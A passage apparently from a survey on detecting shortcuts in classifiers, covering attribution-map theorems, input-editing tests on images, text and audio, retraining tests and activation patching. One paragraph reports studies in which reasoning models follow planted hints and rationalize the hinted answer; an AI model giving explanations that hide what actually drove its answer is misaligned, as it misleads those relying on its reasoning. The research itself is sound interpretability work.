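Kuturin and colleagues also checked how well the maps matched the edited part of the photograph. The strongest point of the edge map, one of the controls, fell inside the edited area 65% of the time, more often than for any method that produced a usable map for every picture. The central blob, another control, was about as good as the best map on another measure of overlap. Experiments with planted shortcuts often judge a map by whether it highlights the mark. These results are a warning about that test, because an edge detector would also highlight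 a crisp hospital tag.

Even the blurring test's results depended on how the researchers removed a region. When they replaced regions with their average colour instead of blurring them on the detector from the first repair, one family of maps switched between seeming better than random maps and seeming worse. They did not repeat this check on the selected detector, so its 12 successes have been shown only for blurring.

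## What can be proved about attribution scores

A proof about an attribution method can cover every network of a certain kind, while an experiment covers only the networks that someone trained. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the map should reveal. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) chose to study whether the map reveals how the output responds when a feature changes a little from its present value.

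The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

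### A score with the wrong sign

Take a model with one feature, f(x) = x² − x, and explain its output at x = 1. Let the baseline consist of two equally likely values, 0.775 and −0.775. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score. The square of 0.775 is about 0.6 and the −x terms cancel, so

score = f(1) − average of f over the baseline = 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

slope at x = 1: 2 × 1 − 1 = +1

Raising x from 1 raises the output, so it would be wrong to read the negative score as "raising x lowers the output". The score and the slope are both correct. The score compares x = 1 with distant inputs, one of which (−0.775) has a high output of about 1.4, while the slope describes how the output changes near x = 1.

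This is one case of a more general result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of the score at x = 1 is wrong at least a quarter of the time. For n = 2 and the baseline above, it is wrong whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

The proof assumes that the baseline values average 0, but the statement of the result omits this condition, and the result can fail without it. With a single baseline value of 0.8, the sign is wrong only when *a* lies between 0.50 and about 0.56, or 2% of the time. A baseline close to the input makes the score behave more like a slope.

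### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output stays flat or rises as a watermark gets slightly brighter. The user sees only the scores for one picture and may decide by any rule, including a coin toss. Call the rule's specificity its chance of answering "flat" when that is true, taking the worst case over all models that are flat near this picture. Its sensitivity is its chance of answering "rises" when that is true, again in the worst case. For any complete and linear method, the theorem gives

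specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "flat" achieves 1 + 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total than 1. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours the user might want to tell apart.

The proof constructs two models that differ near the input but have the same score. Let the watermark's brightness t be 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and consider changes of up to 0.1:

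- Model A has an output of 1 everywhere between t = 0.9 and t = 1.1.
- Model B rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over the same range and passes through 1 at t = 1.

Nothing so far determines either model's output at t = 0, so we can extend both to that point in straight lines and give each an output of 1 there. Model A is then flat, while model B falls from 1 to 0.5 and then climbs. Both get the score f(1) − f(0) = 0. A rule that uses only this score must treat the two models alike, so its chances of being right about A and right about B add up to 1.

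Other lines could give both models any other score, or give completely different scores to two models that are identical near the picture. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since the other features can contribute nothing.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such constructions. ReLU networks qualify because large enough ones can reproduce any piecewise linear function. For linear models, which do not qualify, these methods do recover how the output responds. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the range of small changes.

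This last condition limits what the theorem implies about shortcuts. If the baseline represents a picture without the tag, and the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the tag's score is exactly the effect of removing it. The theorem, however, concerns small changes to the tag rather than its removal. When features interact, the score can differ from the effect of removal. For the model max(h, t) with both the horse and the tag present, the Shapley value gives the tag one half, although removing the tag alone changes nothing.

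Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the inference they warn against. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measured benefit. The example fits the theorem imperfectly, because the theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or does not.

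### How trained networks compare

The plain gradient does answer the question for small enough changes, since it is the slope at the input. How small depends on the model. For min(1, 5t) at t = 1, the gradient of 0 is correct for reductions in t of up to 0.8, but not for larger ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result with a size of change that depends on the model, although they word it as if one size worked for all models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee even for tiny changes, because their scores still depend on the distant baseline.

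To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, covering subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were image collections. For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the scores could predict which way the output would move and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature.

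SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method did about as well as guessing on the images. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs for random variations of the input.

The theorem cannot fully explain the image results, because it does not apply to the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, which would make the gradient a better guide. The image test also differed greatly from a search for shortcuts. It treated every pixel as a feature and changed ten sampled pixels one at a time, whereas a hospital tag covers many pixels that appear or disappear together. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test groups.

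The theorem can be criticized for requiring a guarantee to hold for every model in the class, including ones that no training run would produce. Model B, which falls and then climbs by just the right amount, looks like one of these. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that the training data or the learning algorithm may give real networks some structure that helps attribution methods. In their experiments, this structure did not seem to help SHAP or Integrated Gradients much with questions about small changes to single features. It may help more with other questions, and attribution maps could often be right even without a guarantee.

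The theorem also assumes that the user sees the scores for only one input. Scores for a second input would help a great deal. In the x² − x example, the score is −0.6 at x = 1 and 0.11 − 0.6 = −0.49 at x = 1.1. The baseline term is the same in both scores, so the output must have risen. But a user who is willing to change the input can compare the two outputs directly, without computing scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly in this way.

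### Features that help without being informative

A score can also describe the model correctly and still mislead. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, illustrated this with two features:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Here y is the correct answer and d is a disturbance unrelated to it, such as the lighting in a photograph. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which always equals y. So x₂ is a suppressor, with a weight of −1 even though it doesn't help predict y by itself.

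For example, suppose y is 1 or −1 and d is −2, 0 or 2, with all combinations equally likely. The model is always right. Setting x₂ to 0 changes its output to y + d, which has the right sign only two thirds of the time.

The weights of such a model depend heavily on the disturbance. If x₂ were d/3 instead of d, its weight would have to be −3, and it would look three times as important as x₁, the feature that contains the answer. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps of a linear model consist of its weights. The basic version of LRP multiplies the weights by the input, so with y = 1 and d = 2 it gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2. The disturbance cancels in the output but remains in the map, and Kindermans and colleagues think this is why such maps look noisy.

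In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out formulas for a similar problem with random noise. Whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor some importance. So do pixel flipping, which removes a feature, and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the examples. These last two methods intervene on the input and measure how much worse the predictions become.

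Interventions therefore still identify suppressors as important, just as maps do. This is correct because the model does rely on x₂, since changing x₂ alone changes the output.

The result of an intervention depends on what the experimenter changes, though. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a change further upstream can leave the output of such a model unchanged. Editing only the part of a photograph that records the lighting changes x₂ and the output. Retaking the photograph in different light changes x₁ and x₂ together, and the output stays at y. Both are reasonable tests of whether the model depends on lighting, but they give opposite results.

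### Two demands on a map

Haufe and colleagues want an attribution method to give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the correct answer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already proposed this condition. Haufe and colleagues consider it necessary for finding faults in models as well as for scientific discovery. For example, if a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a regulator would want to know whether the model is using sex to predict performance or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature.

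This differs from asking that a map show what the model relies on. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) drew a similar distinction between two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in the features that are not yet switched on. The interventional version ignores the features already known when filling in the rest, while the observational version uses values that usually occur together with them.

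In one example, a model predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but the observational version also gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model did use.

Chen and colleagues then tried both versions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so an applicant who wanted to change the model's decision would need that one. In the other task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they found more of the 40 with the observational ranking. They conclude that the right version depends on the purpose, and that most uses of attribution call for the version that is true to the model.

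Wilming and colleagues' formulas show that the observational version can also give importance to a suppressor, so being true to the data in this sense still does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues. The table shows how the methods' scores differ in the lighting example. In both columns the correct answer is 1, and each cell gives the score of x₁ followed by that of x₂.

| Method | x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
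|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline 0), interventional SHAP | 3, −2 | 1, 0 |
| Observational SHAP | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Covariance with the output | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

When x₁ = 3, y must be 1, so the observational version gives x₂ no credit. But when x₁ = 1, either y = 1 and there is no disturbance, or y = −1 and the disturbance is 2. Only x₂ can distinguish these cases, and it gets half the credit. So x₂ is informative only together with x₁. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as a case of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes of the same thing become associated once that thing is known.

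The correction in the last row of the table replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which meets the demand for association in this example. Brain researchers still use it; for example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that make predictions from connections between brain regions. However, the correction has the opposite weakness. If the data contained a third feature equal to y that the model ignored, its covariance with the output would also be 1, but removing it would not repair the model.

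*cc-Shapley* points out that testing each feature's association with the answer separately can also rule out features that matter only in combination. Suppose two marks each appear independently on a random half of the pictures, and the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one is present. Neither mark alone is associated with the answer, but together they determine it. A method required to score both marks at zero could not explain a classifier that always answers correctly.

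A shortcut involves both a model's reliance on a feature and that feature's association with the label. An attribution map that is faithful to the model can at best establish the reliance. For example, Clark and colleagues trained networks with watermarks on half of each class. Because the watermark was equally common in every class, even a correct score for it could not have revealed a shortcut.

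A map that marks a suppressor may still be useful, because suppressors can cause errors. If a new camera recorded the lighting as 2d instead of d, the model would output y − d and start to make mistakes.

### When two features carry the same information

Suppose two tags nearly always appear on the same pictures. A network can learn to use either one, and training it again from a different random start may change which one it uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

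- It is faithful, meaning that whenever one feature has a higher score than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
- It is stable, meaning that the same ranking applies to every model that retraining might produce.
- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features, without ties. This is unrelated to the rule that scores must add up.

The proof assumes that some trained models score tag A above tag B and others score B above A. A complete ranking must put one tag first, say A. If the ranking is also stable, it puts A first even for the models that score B higher, so it is not faithful to those models.

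The assumption is plausible when the two tags are interchangeable in the data, because swapping the inputs of any model that favours A gives an equally accurate model that favours B. The central theorem needs no other assumption, and the researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

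They also measured how often rankings change by training 50 models made of decision trees on a breast cancer dataset and ranking the features by SHAP. Two measurements of the cell nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Of all pairs of features, 37% flipped more than 10% of the time. That share fell to 23% when they kept the training and test data fixed, so some of the instability came from using different data for each model.

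In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features whose order of importance flipped in more than 10% of the models. Correlation alone was not enough to cause flips. A dataset of consumer loans had three correlated pairs but no flips, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many models and accepting ties. But the order of the perimeter and the area still flipped about 30% of the time in averages of 25 models. It never flipped in averages of 50, but there were only 50 models to draw from, so every such average was presumably the same.

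Each map may still describe its own model correctly, and someone investigating a single deployed classifier does not need stability. The problem arises when someone examines one network and concludes that networks trained on the same data rely on tag A rather than tag B. Interventions on the input do not avoid this problem, because the proof applies to any way of scoring features. On the breast cancer data, permutation importance was less stable than SHAP, with 91% of pairs flipping more than 10% of the time, compared with 41% for SHAP.

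## Editing the input to test a suspected reason

An experimenter who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can change the tag and run the classifier again. The result applies only to that classifier and doesn't require interpreting an attribution map. It can still mislead if the edit changes more than the tag, or if the classifier relies on another cue once the tag has changed.

### How to run the test

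A careful version has five steps:

1. Name the feature precisely enough that anyone could say whether an input contains it.
2. Remove it from inputs that contain it, and insert it into inputs that don't.
3. Leave everything else in the input as it was.
4. Record how the score and the answer change over many inputs.
5. Make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the same inputs, and compare the effects.

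Lapuschkin and colleagues did the second step when they cut the source tag out of horse pictures and pasted it next to a car. The spurious score is one way to do the fourth step.

Suppose erasing a tag lowers the horse score by an average of 0.50 across 200 pictures, while erasing an equally large patch elsewhere lowers it by 0.05. General damage to the picture explains about 0.05 of the fall, and the loss of the tag's content explains about 0.45. Large effects in opposite directions can average to zero, so experimenters should also report the change for each picture.

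Removal shows whether the feature was necessary for the score on that input, and insertion shows whether the feature can change the score. The table gives the results for three simple models, where h and t stand for the horse and the tag as before.

| Score | Remove the tag from a tagged horse picture | Add the tag to a picture of a car |
|---|---|---|
| h + 3t | 4 → 1 | 0 → 3 |
| min(h, t) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
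| min(1, h + t) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Pasting tags onto cars or erasing them from horse pictures can each miss a model that relies on the tag. The model min(h, t) passes the pasting test because it labels a picture "horse" only when both a horse and a tag are present. Erasing the tag from a horse picture doesn't change the output of min(1, h + t), even though that model labels any tagged car a horse.

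Comparing inputs that have the feature with inputs that lack it is easier than editing, but it gives weaker evidence. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, so drains are common in X-rays of the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. This gap suggests that the network relied on drains, but the disease may also be easier to see in the patients who had them. Erasing the drains from the same X-rays would keep the patients and their lungs constant.

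### Cues in text

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ran both kinds of comparison on the same models. In their main task, a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A model can do fairly well on such data by counting shared words or checking for the word "never".

A language model proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava discarded faulty and duplicate programs and kept only patterns associated with an answer in two separate portions of the data. They then selected ten of the remaining patterns.

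They then screened the patterns on two trained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, using unedited examples. They took the examples where a pattern was present but its usual answer was wrong, and checked whether the model still gave that answer unusually often. Both models did so for all ten patterns.

GPT-4o then rewrote each pair of sentences as little as possible to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked the meaning. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, but RoBERTa on only six. For the three that only BERT used, RoBERTa's probabilities moved by less than three percentage points. The screening had therefore pointed to patterns that RoBERTa hardly relied on, presumably because sentences with these patterns also contain other signs of a contradiction.

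| Pattern | Usual answer | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall after removal (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

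An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when the pattern is present. The edits confirmed every pattern for at least one model except the one with the strongest association. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association does not guarantee that a model relies on the pattern. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. Its average fall of 7.4 points is larger than for some confirmed patterns, and it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few cases to establish the effect.

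The edits also had two known flaws. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, six had changed the correct answer, so a model should change its answer in those cases. And when several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore call each measured effect an upper limit on what the single pattern contributes. This holds only if the other patterns shift the model's answers in the same direction.

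These flaws matter more in their second task, recognising toxic comments. Removing religious words lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 43 points, but some of that drop may have occurred because GPT-4o also deleted insults in the same edit. When GPT-4o had to leave the other patterns in place, nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. The largest effect, about 66 points, came from words like "idiot" and "stupid". Listing these words as a shortcut is odd, since an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic.

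For film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 word patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, because words like "awful" are legitimate evidence of a bad review. However, each rewrite had to stay as negative as the original, so GPT-4o probably replaced one negative word with another. The result shows that the model did not depend on those particular words, though it may still rely on negative words in general.

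Researchers use insertion to study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They add a hint that points to one option of a multiple-choice question and count how often the model switches to it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the average rate for 12 such models ranged from 20.2% to 44.6%. Hints that only rearranged the options had the least effect. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested three smaller models, which followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. Hints that appeal to consistency ranked fifth of six in effectiveness in *Lie to Me* but first in *Catching rationalization in the act*, where the model had to explain an answer already filled in for it. A result for one wording and one set of questions may therefore not carry over to others. Such rates also need a control, because a model asked the same question twice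 without a hint may switch to the same option by chance.

### New backgrounds for old objects

Comparing existing pictures can also mislead researchers about the effect of backgrounds. CounterAnimals splits animal photographs into an "easy" and a "hard" set according to how well CLIP recognises the animals against different backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi found in *Concept Regions Matter* that CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard one. The animals in the two sets also differ in pose, size and angle, so backgrounds may not explain the whole gap.

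To find out which part of a picture led to an answer, they sorted each picture's patches into seven groups by similarity. They then blocked the network's attention to one group at a time and mapped how much worse the picture matched the name of the predicted class. They counted an error as background-driven if the map mostly overlapped with the background. Only 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set were background-driven. Most errors were confusions between similar animals.

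This masking changes the network's attention and leaves the pixels alone, so it is partly an internal intervention. *Concept Regions Matter* describes it as blocking the patches in every layer, but according to its supplement, the blocking happens only in the final block. By then, other patches may have taken in information from the blocked ones, which would make a region look less important than it was.

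Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a collection of 33,000 edited pictures. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a living room and a railway track. The accuracy of one CLIP model fell by an average of 23.78 points on these pictures. It fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live by streams), but hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes.

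Some of this fall may be due to the editing rather than the new backgrounds. In a study with 41 people, the edited pictures scored 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the main object, so the editing probably didn't ruin the objects, but a network may react to traces of editing that people cannot see. A better control would be to have the same editing model redraw each object's usual background and measure how far accuracy fell.

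The share of background-driven errors rose from 6.7% on CounterAnimals to 15.6% on the new backgrounds. This rise seems small beside the fall in accuracy, but the measure is better at detecting errors caused by a new background that sways the model than errors caused by the loss of an old one it needed. Suppose CLIP needs to see water to recognise a water ouzel. If the bird were on a sofa, CLIP might mistake it for another bird, and the map would then highlight the bird itself. The error would count as a confusion between similar animals, even though the missing water caused it.

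The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* also gives direct evidence of sway. CLIP's most frequent answers on railway tracks included "bullet train" and "freight car", although neither was among the 33 classes.

The background mattered more when the object was smaller. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models related to CLIP on the new backgrounds, then on versions of the same pictures with a smaller object and more background. The background drove between 14.0% and 36.0% of each model's errors on the first set and between 28.4% and 50.7% on the second, and the share rose for every model.

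### Covering the lungs

Experimenters can also remove the legitimate evidence and leave everything else. A classifier that still recognises lung disease with the lungs covered must be using something else. This test is useful when nobody knows what the shortcut might be.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained networks to recognise five conditions, using a collection of 93,203 chest X-rays. They then tested the networks on X-rays with the lungs blacked out and on X-rays with everything except the lungs blacked out. For all five conditions, the networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. For three conditions, their performance with only the lungs was close to guessing or worse.

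A radiology resident also looked at masked X-rays. With the lungs covered, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which covering the lungs does not hide.

As this case shows, the area outside the lungs can be relevant. Fluid around the lungs may also extend beyond the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore also covered a rectangle around both lungs, which hides much more of the relevant anatomy.

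Covering the lungs also changes the network's internal representation of an X-ray less than covering everything else does. The representation's cosine similarity with the original was 0.90 when the lungs were covered and 0.76 when only the lungs were visible. The poor results with only the lungs may therefore be partly due to how strange the images looked. The good results without the lungs are harder to explain this way, because damaging an image seldom helps a classifier find the right answer.

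Masks can introduce new cues. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma from eye photographs with everything blacked out except the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma pictures but not in the healthy ones, the networks separated the two groups perfectly. Disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma, so the networks were responding to the outline of the mask.

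### Training again on the edited inputs

A masked picture may differ from the network's training data, and the network can fail on it for that reason alone. *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) reports that ResNet-50 classified a panda as a soccer ball and a brambling (a small bird) as a crossword puzzle after parts of the pictures were covered. A lower score for "brambling" in such a picture is poor evidence that the network needed the covered parts.

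This problem motivated a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers take every training and test picture and remove the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest. They then train a new network on the altered pictures and compare its drop in accuracy with the drop caused by removing random pixels. Because the new network was trained on masked pictures, the masked test pictures are no longer off-distribution.

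But retraining produces a different network, so it can show which cues the data offer but not which ones the original network uses. If accuracy stays high, the remaining pixels contain enough information for the task, but the original network may still have relied on the removed ones. The EEG study had the same limitation when it removed electrodes and retrained.

In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (2021), Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues retrained networks on a collection where the Covid-19 images came from different sources than the others. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of a network designed for Covid-19 screening.

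| X-rays used for training and testing | Version 3A | Version 4A |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| Lungs blacked out | 0.903 | 0.913 |
| Rectangles around the lungs blacked out | 0.847 | 0.863 |

The lungs were practically unnecessary for doing well on this collection, so a high score on such a collection is no evidence that a network has learned to recognise Covid-19. The lower accuracy with rectangles suggests that the outline of the lungs, or something near them, helped. But these figures are not enough to tell whether the network trained on complete X-rays used the lungs.

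Sourget and colleagues also retrained their networks on X-rays with the lungs and the area around them masked. These networks reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, while a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. On complete X-rays from another collection, the networks trained without the lungs scored between 0.52 and 0.58 for the five conditions, hardly better than guessing. Most of what they had learned was therefore specific to the original collection.

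Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, did the equivalent with sound. They examined five collections of recordings that researchers use to develop tests for illnesses that affect speech. For each collection, they trained one classifier on the full recordings and another on only the parts without speech. They repeated this after filtering out background noise. The table shows F1 scores for one of the three sets of sound features they tried.

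| Collection | Task | Full recording | Silence only | Silence, noise filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

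Jouaiti and Ma conclude that classifiers often do at least as well with silence as with speech, but their results vary more between datasets than this suggests. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma could use it only to test whether a classifier recognised the recording site, and silence is unsurprisingly enough for that. TORGO has 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set, so its scores are very uncertain. On MDVR-KCL, classifiers did much worse with silence than with speech.

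In DAIC-WOZ, about three quarters of the participants are not depressed. On a test set with the same proportions, a classifier that always predicted "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66. With another set of features, classifiers scored 0.66 on the full recordings and 0.67 on silence. These scores nearly match because neither classifier did better than one that ignores the sound.

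NeuroVoz is more convincing because it has 112 speakers and similar numbers of patients and healthy people. With the other two sets of features, silence scored 0.71 and 0.68, almost the same as the full recordings, but 0.54 and 0.48 after noise filtering. This suggests the background noise differed between patients and healthy speakers, even though, according to the collection's protocol, everyone was recorded in the same conditions with the same equipment.

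An experiment on the TORGO data also shows how retraining can leave a suspicion unresolved. Shapley values suggested that one classifier relied mainly on loudness, which depends partly on the distance to the microphone. Jouaiti and Ma made all the recordings equally loud and trained again. The new classifier scored 0.83, compared with 0.82 before, and other features now had the highest Shapley values. The first classifier may well have relied on loudness, even though retraining without loudness differences produced a classifier that did just as well.

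Some networks let researchers remove part of a picture without painting over it or retraining the network. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, 196 in this case, and processes them as a list. Kang and colleagues left patches out of the list, and the transformers still recognised the panda and the brambling. The gaps might affect the transformers in other ways, since they were trained on complete pictures, but this method avoids adding black squares that a network could misclassify as a crossword.

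They then left out one patch at a time and compared the most influential patch outside the object's box with the most influential one inside. In some pictures, the outside patch covered a watermark. On average, the outside patch mattered most, relative to the inside one, for space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls. Not all of these are shortcuts, since the area around a space bar is the rest of the keyboard, which is a good reason to expect a space bar.

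### When one cue can replace another

Removing one patch at a time can miss a feature the model uses, even with better masks. When a picture contains both a horse and a tag and either is enough for the full score, as with min(1, h + t), removing just one leaves the score unchanged. Adding the tag to a picture without a horse would reveal the tag's effect, as would removing both.

An attribution map can be more informative here than erasing the tag. Starting from a baseline with neither cue, Integrated Gradients assigns half of the attribution to the horse and half to the tag. That result would be a reason to test the tag further, whereas someone who only erased the tag would stop looking.

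The Covid-19 X-rays seem to contain cues of this kind. Sadre and colleagues found that networks did not need the lungs. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that, on a closely related collection, blacking out everything except the lungs before training and testing left the performance of four networks unchanged. But these networks found only 43% to 71% of Covid-19 cases in X-rays from a different collection, down from 80% to 87%. This suggests that the lung region also contains shortcuts.

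The paper attributes the problem to differences in overall intensity, such as contrast and noise, present both inside and outside the lungs. Covering one region leaves these cues intact everywhere else. To test for them, an experimenter would have to change the contrast or noise of the whole image, much as Kuturin and colleagues converted whole files to expose the shortcut in their detector of AI-generated photographs.

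Testing combinations of patches takes many more runs than testing patches one at a time. Removing each patch of a 196-patch picture once takes 196 runs, but removing every pair takes 19,110. Testing for cues spread over three or more patches takes far more.

### Searching without a suspect

All these tests start from a suspicion about a tag, a background or a word. An attribution map can prompt this suspicion, as it did for the horse tag and the markers on chest X-rays. Even an unreliable map can be useful, because editing the input then shows whether the suspicion was right. But if the map misses a shortcut, the experimenter won't learn from it what to edit.

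Bilodeau and colleagues propose doing without the map and querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature near its present value, choose n random values in the range of interest, run the model on each, and conclude that it does if any of the outputs moves far enough. This never raises a false alarm about a model whose output stays flat. If the output does move by at least ε somewhere within a range of size δ, and can never change more than L times as fast as the input, then the chance of noticing is

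sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The limit L ensures that any change in the output extends over a stretch of values, so enough random queries will eventually land there. Without it, the output could jump at a single point that no random query would hit.

For example, if ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, each query has a 0.4 chance of revealing the change, and at least one of five queries will reveal it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. No rule based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores can offer a comparable guarantee, even if the model satisfies the same limit.

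But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark that covers ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a sensitivity of about 90%. This fits each extra pixel multiplying the chance of success by 0.4, since 0.4¹⁰ is about 1 in 9,500. By the same reasoning, 20 pixels would need about 200 million runs. The limit L is also hard to know for a real network. If the output can change ten times as fast, even a single feature needs 57 queries instead of five.

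The random search needs so many runs mostly because the experimenter doesn't know what to look for. It has to try arbitrary combinations of pixel values, and nearly all of them look like specks of noise that would never appear in normal use. An experimenter who already suspects the watermark can treat its pixels as one feature that is either present or absent, and needs only two runs per picture, plus the controls.

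## Changing the network's internal states

Some information is hard to change in the input because it is spread throughout. A watermark covers a known set of pixels, but a background blur affects most of a picture. A written biography can show its subject's gender in the pronouns, the first name and the choice of adjectives, and changing all of these would produce a different biography. Inside a network, the same information may be concentrated in a few numbers, which an experimenter can change without changing the input.

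### Ablation and patching, step by step

A language model computes a list of numbers for each word, layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. In an internal intervention, the experimenter pauses this computation at some layer, changes some of the numbers and lets the remaining layers run on the changed numbers.

Ablation replaces a component's activity with a value that should carry no information about the input, such as zero or the component's average over many inputs. The component can be a single unit, an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text) or a whole layer.

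Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the example of a model that has to choose between "is" and "are":

1. Run the model on "The teacher" and record m = log P("are") − log P("is").
2. Run it on "The teachers" and save the activity of one unit.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, but overwrite that unit with the saved value, and record the new m.
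4. Subtract the first m from the new one.

Suppose m is −3 in the first run and −1 in the patched run, so the unit's effect is 2. If m is 3 for "The teachers", the difference in m between the two inputs is 6, and patching this unit reproduces a third of it.

Single units are often hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity x at some layer as a sum of a few learned features, chosen from many thousands:

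x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of learned feature i for this input (usually zero), b is a constant and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder does not capture. In the small model that Marks and colleagues studied, ε made up 1% to 15% of the variance. To remove a learned feature, the experimenter subtracts fᵢvᵢ from x and leaves everything else, including ε, unchanged.

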